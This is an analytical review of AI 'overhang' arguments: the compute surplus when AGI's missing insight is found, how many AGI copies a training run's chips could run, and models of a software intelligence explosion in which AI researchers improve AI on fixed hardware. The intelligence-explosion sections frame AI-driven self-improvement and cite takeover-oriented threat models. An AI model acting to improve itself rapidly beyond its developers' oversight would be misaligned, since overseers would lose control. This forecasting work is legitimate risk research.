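Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, has developed the most detailed recent version of the argument. He set it out in 2025 and returned to it in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026). He doesn't believe large language models (LLMs) will ever become AGI, whatever developers add to them. He expects them to be replaced by a different type of AI that learns more like the brain does.

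Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The genome is too small to hold a very complicated design, and human brains haven't changed much since people lived on the African savannah. Yet people with those brains invented farming, science and rockets. He infers that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses a fairly simple and very powerful learning method that nobody has yet worked out.

Byrnes guesses that training an AGI with such a method would take a thousandth of the compute used to train the leading LLM of 2022. That model was GPT-4, trained with about 2×10²⁵ operations, so R would be about 2×10²². The previous section's rough figure for A in late 2026 was 1.8×10²⁸. On these numbers, the waiting overhang is already about 900,000, or almost six orders of magnitude. Ten H100 chips could train the AGI in about two months. Byrnes therefore expects that tens of thousands of groups worldwide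 could train one once they knew how.

He also expects the final stage to be short. Once the new method is clearly relevant to AGI, he thinks getting far beyond human ability might take zero to about 30 person-years of further work, and no more than two calendar years. He expects the method itself to arrive in 5 to 25 years, but he isn't very confident in that estimate.

The brain is good evidence that a far more efficient method than today's is possible, but weaker evidence that somebody will find it all at once. A simple theory can take decades of partial discoveries to work out, and if some of those are useful, R will fall in stages.

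Ryan Greenblatt made an objection along these lines. Somebody should have a weaker version of a much more powerful method before anyone has the complete version. Suppose the first crude attempt would need 10³² operations to reach AGI, a better one 10³⁰ and the next 10²⁸. Companies would see the method's promise well before it was finished and start spending on it. By the bound above, the overhang when one of them succeeded would be at most the size of the last improvement, here a hundredfold, rather than the total improvement from the crude version to the finished one.

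Byrnes replies that weak versions will not look promising. LLMs can already do so much that a crude rival would seem useless next to them, and few people would pay for it. By the time the rival can do something LLMs can't, its developers will have done most of the difficult work. He compares this to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games from scratch. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human is hard, but getting it from there to far beyond any human takes little extra work.

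Byrnes argues convincingly that researchers with an unfashionable method might well make a lot of progress without many people noticing. But for the overhang to be as large as he thinks, those researchers must also fail to train AGI themselves until the method is nearly complete, even though ten chips would eventually be enough. That requires the last few improvements to be enormous. AlphaZero shows that a good method can keep improving past human level, but it doesn't show that its inventors found that method in one step.

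Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a more general reason to expect small steps. Thousands of researchers and billions of dollars a year go into making AI more capable, and an effort of that size splits into many subproblems. If progress depends on solving all of them, the unsolved ones will soon limit the gains from a breakthrough on any one. If different solutions can substitute for each other, total progress is the sum of many contributions, and jumps in individual contributions tend to average out. Researchers also try the easy ideas first, so a single insight with a huge effect gets harder to find.

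The report checks this against the history of technology. It cites a search by Katja Grace and colleagues for extremely rapid progress on measures that people were trying to improve. They found several jumps equivalent to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, but only after searching widely, and Grace concluded that such a jump in AI was fairly unlikely. Byrnes concedes that late breakthroughs in profitable technologies are rare, though he mentions a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, which people could have invented much earlier.

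The DeepMind report projects that capabilities will rise fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort, but it makes no such assumption about calendar time. It also says that its historical argument may fail for a sufficiently large paradigm shift, which could create a new set of subproblems and a different rate of progress. DeepMind would then fundamentally reconsider its approach to safety. Byrnes predicts such a shift. Past jumps have been rare, which is a reason to think his scenario improbable, but DeepMind's safety plan isn't designed to handle it.

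### Whether algorithmic progress comes in jumps

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Forecasters often treat this decline as a smooth trend. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which inventions were responsible for it.

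They began with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They changed one component at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Individually, most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. The gains also overlapped, so a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network, whereas multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7.

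The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extending the trend, they estimated an advantage of about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer was new. At 2023 levels, they attributed a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers, and a further 3.7-fold gain to a 2022 correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training data. These two changes made up 88 per cent of the progress they could account for, measured in orders of magnitude. They concluded that algorithmic progress is "more punctuated" than smooth exponential trends suggest.

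This is better evidence for jumps than anything from chess, but it depends on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the 2023 estimate is for runs of about 10²² operations, so a small error in the measured trend would change the result a lot. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and most improvements in data, and it ends in 2023.

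Better data could make overall progress smoother. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer, because it includes better data. Companies usually improve their data by paying experts, filtering text and generating new examples, and it is hard to see how that work could suddenly produce a thousandfold gain. Byrnes gives the example of nanochat, a recent project that matched OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 for $73, about 600 times less than the original cost. He suggests that several much smaller gains could together explain the reduction: eightfold from better data, sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from making better use of the machines.

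He nevertheless thinks the history of LLMs supports his view. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the 2022 correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018. This suggests to him that people who adopt a new method soon get close to the best it can do. If a brain-like method behaved the same way, R would fall almost to its minimum soon after the first success. He admits that the analogy isn't very strong evidence.

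Other figures suggest much faster progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from a research institute that worries about extinction from AI, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. A reader of the LessWrong version objected that a few models drove the result, chiefly Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. An average also doesn't show the size of the steps, since a 60-fold gain in a year could come from one discovery or about six successive doublings.

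DeepSeek-V3 looks more like the second. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained it in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek combined several improvements, including a method that needs less memory and a design that uses only part of the network at a time. The most important improvements worked best at large scale.

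The Transformer is the largest single step in this record, and at the time it was worth a little under two orders of magnitude. If the insight that completes AGI were that size, the waiting overhang would be at most about 80-fold. That would be a serious surplus, four times the scale-up overhang in late 2026, but far less than a million-fold. Developers also spent years enlarging their training runs before they got most of the Transformer's benefit, so even that step did not lead immediately to the capabilities of today's models.

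However, waiting can also make the step larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that an algorithm that would make training three times as efficient if researchers found it today might make it 100 times as efficient if they found it later and used it with more compute. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2023, its advantage would have been several times what it was in 2017, and it would also have run on much better hardware. For inventions like this, a later discovery increases A and also makes the reduction in R larger.

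But the same property makes a long wait less likely. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. Even a badly made Transformer would then be perhaps 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a well-made one, and researchers could hardly miss it. Gundlach and colleagues likewise argue that limits on compute make such algorithms harder to discover as well as less useful. This is a problem for Sandberg's picture, in which hardware accumulates for decades without helping anybody find the software. It matters less for Byrnes, who expects a method that would already work well on a handful of chips.

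### Finding the insight sooner

Under this meaning of overhang, Altman's remark about shorter timelines can be true. If researchers find the missing insight five years earlier, chips have five fewer years to accumulate. With A growing 1.5-fold a year, the overhang is about an eighth of what it would have been.

The benefit comes only from finding the insight sooner. A company that builds more data centres or trains larger LLMs may believe it is hurrying towards AGI, but if current methods can't get there, it is mostly adding to the hardware that will be available when the insight is found. The effect would be worse if the LLM boom also drew researchers away from ideas that could replace LLMs, because the insight would then take longer to find.

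Faster chip production could in principle avoid increasing the overhang if it sped up the search enough. In the table's ten-year wait, A grows 1.5-fold a year and the overhang reaches 58. If new factories raise the growth to twofold a year and the insight still takes ten years, the overhang reaches about 1,000. To keep it at 58, the extra chips would have to help researchers find the insight in less than six years. That is conceivable, on Forethought's argument, for algorithms whose advantages appear only at scale. It is very unlikely if Sandberg is right that the search consists of slow steps in sequence.

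Sandberg considered what to do if a late, sharp transition seemed probable. He suggested trying to remove the software bottleneck early, but presumed that this would be very hard, since somebody would already have done it if it were easy. Another option was brain emulation, which means copying the workings of a particular brain into a computer. He thought that faster work on scanning and neuroscience could make emulation arrive while hardware was still the limit, but if the neuroscience took too long, surplus hardware would build up before emulation too. He also mentioned slowing Moore's law, the long-running improvement in chips, but asked who would want to do that.

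Finding the insight early helps least in the case that worries Byrnes most. If the overhang is about 900,000 today and A keeps growing threefold a year, a five-year delay would raise it to roughly 200 million. But a society that could not cope with an overhang of 200 million would probably not cope with one of 900,000 either. To avoid a large overhang in that scenario, researchers would have needed to find the method decades ago, when no project could yet afford a run of 2×10²² operations.

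## Enough compute to run many copies

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. This can happen even if no missing idea delays the software. Like Sandberg, AI Impacts contrasts this with a world in which cheap hardware comes last, so the first powerful AI is expensive and stays rare.

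This definition concerns running AI. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a developer who trains an AGI as soon as anyone can afford to will still own enough chips to run many copies at once.

### How many copies a training run pays for

Dividing the compute used to train a language model by the compute it needs to generate one token gives an estimate of this overhang. Let N be the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D the number of tokens in its training data. To generate one token, the chips do about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. In training, they do the same work to predict each token, then about twice that work to calculate how the parameters should change. That makes 6N operations per token and 6ND for the whole run. Dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D, so the compute that trained the model could generate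 about three times as many tokens as the model trained on. N cancels out, so this ratio doesn't depend on the model's size.

Suppose D is 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion tokens. The training compute could then generate 3×10¹⁴ tokens. A copy that runs continuously at ten tokens a second produces about 3.15×10⁸ tokens a year, so the training compute could run about 950,000 copies for a year. If training took 100 days, the same chips could run about 3.5 million copies at once.

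The calculation assumes that chips generate text as efficiently as they train on it, that copies use no compute for reading, and that training consists only of predicting a fixed body of text. It also treats ten tokens a second as the output of one worker. Davidson meant that rate as a generous allowance for everything a person writes, says and thinks. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 LessWrong post, compares it with other benchmarks, including reading speed (about 5 tokens a second) and an estimate of a person's internal monologue by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (about 1.7). Using Aschenbrenner's figure would multiply the number of copies by about six.

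Davidson estimated that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run 300,000 copies of it. He expected ten times as many copies of each successor, assuming ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. This agrees with the 3D rule, under which the number of copies depends only on the amount of training data. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, expects millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Holden Karnofsky made the highest of these estimates in his Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He put the figure at several hundred million copies running for a year, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He relied on a forecast in which training takes far more compute, relative to running, than it does for today's language models. By the 3D rule, 300 million copies would require about 3×10¹⁶ training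 tokens, 300 times as many as in the example.

A lab can also run copies on chips it didn't use for training. By the rough figures given earlier, OpenAI's fleet in late 2026 could do about nineteen training runs the size of GPT-6 Astra's at once, so it could run about nineteen times as many copies as the training chips alone. Running more copies avoids many of the difficulties of enlarging a training run, because copies that work on separate tasks can run in different data centres, and some can use older chips. Chips that already serve last year's model to customers could quickly switch to the new one.

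The number of copies that could run on chips outside the lab depends on who has access to the model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI compute is probably outside frontier AI, so a developer might be able to rent much more. *Counting AGIs* gives two reasons to doubt this. Rival companies would want the same chips, and a government that built AGI might restrict it to secure sites.

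### The argument from Llama 3

*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) uses figures for real hardware to estimate how many copies of a model its training cluster could run. Meta had trained Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a cluster of about 24,000 H100 chips. One H100 could generate about 2,000 tokens a second with a model of that size. At 40 tokens a second per copy, each chip could run 50 copies, and the cluster could run about 1.2 million.

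devrandom assumed that roughly the same ratio would hold for an AGI built like a language model. A single AGI might replace one worker and present little risk, but a million could amount to a "collective superintelligence", Bostrom's term for a group whose combined ability far exceeds that of any existing organisation. The copies would have identical parameters, so an improvement to one could go to all of them, which is impossible with human workers.

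The most technical objection came from the commenter jacob_cannell, who argued that memory would limit the number of copies long before arithmetic speed did. All the copies on a machine can share one set of parameters, but each needs its own working memory, called a KV cache, for the text it has read and written so far. He imagined an AGI with 100 trillion parameters in which each copy's cache took 1 per cent as much memory as the model. A million copies would then need on the order of 10 million chips, or about ten chips per copy, whereas devrandom's figure was 50 copies per chip.

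devrandom, in *All of devrandom's Comments + Replies*, asked whether training wouldn't need the extra memory too, in which case the ratio would survive. jacob_cannell answered that it wouldn't, because in training the chips can process all the words of a text in parallel, while a model that is writing has to produce them one after another. To keep the chips busy, an operator must run many copies side by side, each with its own cache. Another commenter pointed out that AI companies charged only three to five times as much for writing a token as for reading one, which suggested a modest penalty. But most requests at the time were short.

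Later data largely support jacob_cannell. Sevilla modelled how fast the Nvidia Blackwell chips in existence at the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6, a large open model. They could generate 20 billion tokens a second with requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with requests of 128,000 tokens, which are more like long coding sessions. Output falls by 97.5 per cent because each copy needs more memory for the longer requests.

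A benchmark that NVIDIA describes measures this directly. It replays recorded sessions of AI agents writing software and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that an H200, which is essentially an H100 with more memory, could support 1.4 agents. A cluster of 24,000 H200s would run about 34,000 agents, far short of 1.2 million. This is only a rough check, because the model in the benchmark isn't Llama. The newer GB300 supported 57.5 agents per chip, so 24,000 of them would run almost 1.4 million. jacob_cannell was right about the hardware of 2024, but devrandom's total looks about right for a cluster of that size two years later.

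Other commenters under *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* accepted the number but questioned what a million copies could do. One of them, snewman, asked why another 1.6 million minds (an earlier version of devrandom's figure) should make such a difference when the world already has 8 billion human ones. snewman also asked why, if AI research were the most valuable thing for the copies to do, far more people weren't already doing it. devrandom replied that the AGI would be considerably more capable than an average person, and that people are poorly organised. The reply has some force, because the relevant comparison is with people who can do a particular job. *Counting AGIs* puts the number of researchers behind recent AI progress between thousands and tens of thousands, and a million capable copies would far outnumber them.

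It is less clear that having more copies can substitute for greater ability. One commenter doubted that a hundred thousand copies of GPT-4 would match a GPT-7, and expected AGI copies to behave like a large organisation, which gets more done than its members could alone but isn't much smarter than they are. Identical copies might also have the same blind spots. These are good reasons not to assume that a million copies would be superintelligent, but they don't show that the copies would be harmless or unimportant. *Counting AGIs* notes that even if AI stopped improving at human level, a hundred million AGIs as productive as typical American workers would nearly double the country's full-time workforce of 135 million.

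### Long reasoning and teams of agents

Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning than they did when devrandom wrote, which adds training compute without adding parameters. If a lab used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the training compute in the worked example could run 1.9 million copies for a year instead of 950,000. But reinforcement learning also teaches models to solve problems by writing out long chains of reasoning, so each piece of work takes more tokens.

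The second effect can be much larger. *Counting AGIs* accounts for it using the number of tokens a model needs for work that a person would do with one. If that number is 1,000, the 950,000 copies do the work of 950 people. An early example was OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which at its highest setting cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, according to *Scaling inference*. devrandom later wrote that OpenAI's reasoning models made the original scenario less likely, since the first AGI might be very expensive to run, which would mean "much less overhang".

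Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a rule of thumb that multiplying inference compute by ten is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of pretraining. By that rule, a lab would have to use about 27 times as much compute on each answer to match the benefit of a tenfold larger pretraining run, and its chips could run only a 27th as many copies. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* concludes that rapid growth in the compute used per answer would reduce the impact of the first human-level models. Few customers will want a million copies if each one costs more than the person it could replace.

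Agents make copies even harder to count. They use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request, according to *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, a post on Nvidia's blog (Koparkar, 2026). An agent that researches a company may start a second agent to compare that company with competitors, and the next step has to read whatever they find. A hundred sessions running at once might therefore be a hundred separate workers, or one worker whose reasoning is split among them.

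Hardware has been improving quickly at this kind of work, though. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power, measured in operations per second, grew only 2.6-fold.

The largest recent estimate of how many agents the world could run is from Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, from 2025 to 2027. They used this to calculate how many GB300-equivalent chips manufacturers could make, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. With the most capable models of 2026, the agents could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, they could work as many hours as 1.9 billion. An agent that never stops works about 4.2 times as many hours as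 a person with a 40-hour week, so the range for the most capable models means roughly 33 to 167 million agents.

Those totals are for all the chips together. OpenAI had about 11 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and a developer with that share could run roughly 4 to 18 million of the most capable current agents. An AGI might need more compute per copy than these agents do, but it would have to need hundreds of times more to limit the developer to tens of thousands of copies.

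### Fewer copies if AGI comes sooner

Shorter timelines make this overhang smaller but don't come close to removing it. Developers have often trained models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed training budget. If they keep using this ratio, the number of training tokens, D, grows with the square root of training compute, and so does the number of copies the training chips can run. The table assumes a 100-day training run and ten tokens a second per copy.

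| Training compute for AGI (operations) | Training tokens | Copies the same chips could run at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 6×10¹² | 200,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 6×10¹³ | 2 million |
| 10²⁹ | 6×10¹⁴ | 20 million |

An AGI trained soon with 10²⁷ operations would start with a tenth as many copies as one trained years later with 10²⁹. Two million copies would still be a very large number of new workers to appear within days, particularly if their owner set them to work on AI research.

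Including the rest of the world's chips makes the difference larger. If capacity to run agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, a two-year delay would multiply the possible copies of any given model by 21. AI Impacts' definition, which devrandom preferred, counts all hardware that somebody could divert to running the AGI. That hardware would remain even if a new paradigm needed smaller training clusters, so one of devrandom's own counterarguments, that such a paradigm might reduce the overhang, seems mistaken.

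*Counting AGIs* points out methods that save compute only in training make AGI arrive sooner, while methods that save compute in running AGI increase the number of copies.

devrandom's other suggestion for shrinking the overhang was to reach AGI early by combining many weaker models, at a higher hardware cost per AGI. This would come closest to AI Impacts' alternative, in which the first powerful AI is expensive and rare, and it is the best case under this meaning for Altman's link between short timelines and a smaller overhang. The main difficulty is that the expense may not last. *Scaling inference* put the fall in inference costs at about tenfold a year. At that rate, a budget that paid for the equivalent of 950 workers when AGI arrived would pay for 95,000 two years later.

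## Better software on the same chips during an intelligence explosion

Reducing the compute needed to run each copy of an AI is one way to get more out of existing chips. If the copies did AI research, they might find such improvements much faster than people do, and use them to build AI that is more capable and also needs less compute to run. The post-AGI overhang is how much they could quickly improve AI using only the compute that built the first AGI.

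### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described the speed of takeoff with a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. When AI first reaches human level, human engineers still do most of the work of improving it. The AI may later pass a "crossover", after which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined. From then on, each improvement increases the optimization power available for the next one.

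In one of his illustrations, outside effort doubles the system's capacity every 18 months, and the system gets easier to improve as it becomes more capable. After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capacity grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months.

Plentiful hardware lowers recalcitrance, because adding more computers is then an easy way to improve an AI. Bostrom wrote that a system that first ran on one PC could grow by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, whereas one that already filled a supercomputer would cost far more to enlarge. He used "hardware overhang" to mean that when human-level software appears, "enough computing power may already be available to run vast numbers of copies" at great speed.

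So his phrase refers to the copies overhang. He discussed better software separately, and guessed that its recalcitrance might be even lower than hardware's. He thought that once a digital mind reached human level, improving its algorithms or knowledge might fairly easily yield orders of magnitude of further gains. This is close to the post-AGI overhang, although he didn't use the word "hardware" for it.

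*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 forum post, objects that a project with a promising AI would already be running it on nearly all the hardware it could get, because researchers would be unlikely to develop such a system on primitive machines for years and scale it up only after finishing it. A commenter under *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, asked a similar question about knowledge. Bostrom had imagined a human-level AI mastering the Library of Congress within a few weeks, and suggested that reading the internet could make an AI far more capable in the same way. The commenter wondered why the AI wouldn't have read most of the internet already, on its way to human level.

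The commenter was right about reading, since developers now train language models on a large part of the internet long before AGI. The objection about hardware is partly right, since labs do keep their chips busy, although mostly with running experiments and serving customers rather than one giant training run. Bostrom allowed that the first human-level AI might come from a large project whose expensive supercomputers would be hard to expand. But neither objection applies to algorithms, because a lab can use every chip it owns and still run inefficient algorithms on them.

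### How to measure the gap

The commenter who proposed the post-AGI overhang in *Taboo "compute overhang"* corrected its definition from a gap in compute to a gap in "intelligence per specified quantity of compute". Suppose a lab trains the first AGI with 10²⁸ operations. Under the first definition, the overhang is the gap between 10²⁸ and the number of operations a better design would need to produce an equally capable AGI. Under the corrected definition, it is the gap in capability between the first AGI and the AI that the better design could produce with the same 10²⁸ operations.

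Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, suspect that there is much less room to cut the compute than to raise the capability. Nobody could train an AGI with as few operations as GPT-4 uses to produce one token, so there is a limit to how far the compute can be cut.

Intelligence has no accepted unit, so researchers usually measure such gains in effective compute, the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If new algorithms got as much from 10²⁸ operations as the first AGI's algorithms would have got from 10³¹, the overhang would be three orders of magnitude. The overhang includes only improvements that AI could find soon after AGI, so its size depends on how fast AI can do research as well as on how much improvement there is to find.

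### The feedback loop, step by step

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a simple model that starts when AI can do all the work of AI research and holds the stock of chips fixed from then on. AI researchers make discoveries that improve the software, so the same chips can run more or better AI researchers, who then make the next discoveries. Each round adds research labour but also uses up the easiest discoveries, so the next improvement takes more work.

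Whether software progress speeds up or slows down depends on r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when another improvement is worth as much. If r is one, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so every doubling takes equally long. If r is above one, the doublings get faster, and if it is below one, they get slower.

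In Forethought's example, a single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of software takes two papers. In the harder case, each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, which makes r about 0.63. In the easier case, each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many, and r is about 1.7.

| Doubling of software | AI researchers | Papers needed, r = 0.63 | Months | Papers needed, r = 1.7 | Months |
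|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If the easier case continued forever, software would become infinitely good after eight months. Real software can't improve without limit, because a fixed number of operations limits what any algorithm can do. The result only means that progress would keep speeding up until something outside the model slowed it down.

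Software can improve quickly even when r is below one. If software first doubles in one month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last. Software would become about 30 times better within a year, which Forethought compares very roughly with the yearly improvement of leading AI systems in 2025, including gains from extra hardware. If r were 3 and the first doubling also took a month, the second would take 19 days and the fifth less than five days.

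### Estimates of how fast and how far

Researchers can estimate r before AGI exists by comparing the growth in human research effort with the improvement in software. Epoch AI's central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle. Forethought gave most weight to image recognition and, after allowing for a fixed stock of chips, put r for AI research at roughly 0.5 to 2. Within that range, progress could either slow or accelerate.

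Davidson and Houlden built a more detailed model to find out how dramatic an explosion would be. Let S be the level of software, L the research labour and C the compute for experiments. The growth rate of software is then proportional to

(L^α × C^(1−α))^λ ÷ S^β

Here α is the importance of labour relative to compute, and λ is below one because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, L grows in proportion to S while C stays fixed, so the growth rate is proportional to S^(λα−β). Progress accelerates if r, the ratio λα/β, is above one. The product λα is written as p, and it determines how strongly the pace changes for a given r.

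They ran many simulations, drawing each of four parameters from a range:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r when AI takes over the research | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software (orders of magnitude) | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p, the effect of extra parallel labour on the pace | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

They concluded that software alone would probably (about 60 per cent) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but was unlikely (about 20 per cent) to compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall rate, and about half of that progress came from extra compute. Three such years took AI from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT. The compressed progress would start from systems that already match human experts at AI research.

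The median values suggest that the explosion depends less on r than its name implies. Median p is 0.3 and β is 0.25, so the pace is proportional to S to the power 0.05, and doubling the software speeds up progress by only about 3.5 per cent. In the model, r also falls as software approaches its limits, and it drops below one after seven or eight doublings. Even so, the median values give three years of progress in about ten months. A constant pace eight times the recent one would take nine months. Almost all of the compression comes from the jump in speed when AI takes over the research. Acceleration after that jump becomes important if r is much higher. At 3.6, with the other values unchanged, each early doubling would take about 14 per cent less time than the last.

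To estimate the size of that jump, Davidson and Houlden assumed that AI would replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. By their formula, the extra copies make progress 2.8 times as fast and the extra speed makes it 5.5 times as fast, for a combined speed-up of about 15 times. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 times because weaker AI systems would probably have found some of the easy improvements already.

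The median for r comes from a longer chain of judgements, which starts with Epoch's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. The estimate doubles to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models. It rises to 4 with improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompts. It then falls to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer move to larger hardware and make the easy discoveries there. A final cut to 1.2 allows for the progress that people would make by 2030. If more capable models had justified a factor of 1.5 instead of 2, the same steps would have ended below one, so the evidence does not really show whether r is above one.

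The distance to the limits is even more uncertain, as Davidson and Houlden say. They estimated that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years of learning. An AGI that took 10²⁸ operations to train could therefore improve by four orders of magnitude before it learned as efficiently as a human. They allowed two to six orders of magnitude for matching human learning, then added four to ten more for improving on it.

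Some of those gains are easy to imagine, since a human expert spends at most a third of the day on relevant study and much of the material is badly presented. The largest possible gain is suggested by a comparison with language models. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but learns from only about 10⁹ moments of experience, which is far too little data for its size by the rule developers use for language models. Davidson and Houlden thought that fixing this might bring a 10-fold to 100,000-fold gain. The rule may not apply to brains, though, and a total gain of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude would be far above anything on record. Epoch found that developers had cut the compute needed to match GPT-2 a hundredfold in three years, and did not find much larger gains over any period.

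### Experiments that need compute

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. They could design better experiments, but once they were using the chips as well as possible, progress would slow as ideas got harder to find.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, puts this objection in its most precise form before answering it. It uses a production function, a formula that economists use to relate output to labour and capital:

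Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, and all three equal 1 today. The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with compute fixed the pace can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ). When ρ is −0.2, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could make software progress at most 32 times as fast as it is now.

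Writers at Epoch AI used a ρ of −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing, and argued that an explosion would stop before efficiency improved tenfold. With that value, the limit is about 6. Other economic estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which put the limit between about 2 and 100.

This limit would constrain the later stages of an explosion more than the first jump in speed. If labour grows 900-fold, as in Davidson and Houlden's scenario, the formula gives about 10 times the current pace when ρ is −0.2, and almost 5 times when it is −0.4. Their median for the initial jump was 8 times, so even the manufacturing estimate allows most of that jump, but it rules out a long period of acceleration afterwards. Their model had no such limit because it set ρ to zero.

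Davidson gives several reasons to think that compute would hold back AI research less than machinery holds back a factory. Economists typically estimated ρ from situations in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by orders of magnitude. Over longer periods, firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and estimates of ρ move closer to zero. AIs that do research and think very fast might reorganise their work within days. The economic data also don't show what happens when workers become cleverer, only when there are more of them. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that making every researcher at a lab as good as its best one would speed up progress sixfold.

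Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and better algorithms don't reduce the compute those need. Davidson answers that algorithmic progress had not slowed over the previous ten years, even though the number of such experiments the world could run had fallen because training runs had grown much faster than the supply of chips.

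This is a good answer to the claim that near-frontier experiments are the only bottleneck. It is weaker evidence that progress could continue on a fixed stock of chips, because the total supply grew quickly throughout those years. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gains they could explain to the Transformer, whose advantage grew with the size of the training run. An AI researcher limited to the compute that the first AGI's developers had would get no more gains of that kind. Davidson and Houlden cut r from 3 to 1.7 to account for this, but that correction is small if most past progress depended on growing hardware.

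Davidson came to think that ρ was most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would therefore probably not hold back the early stages of an explosion but might well do so after a few orders of magnitude. He gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute would grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. He called these numbers very tentative.

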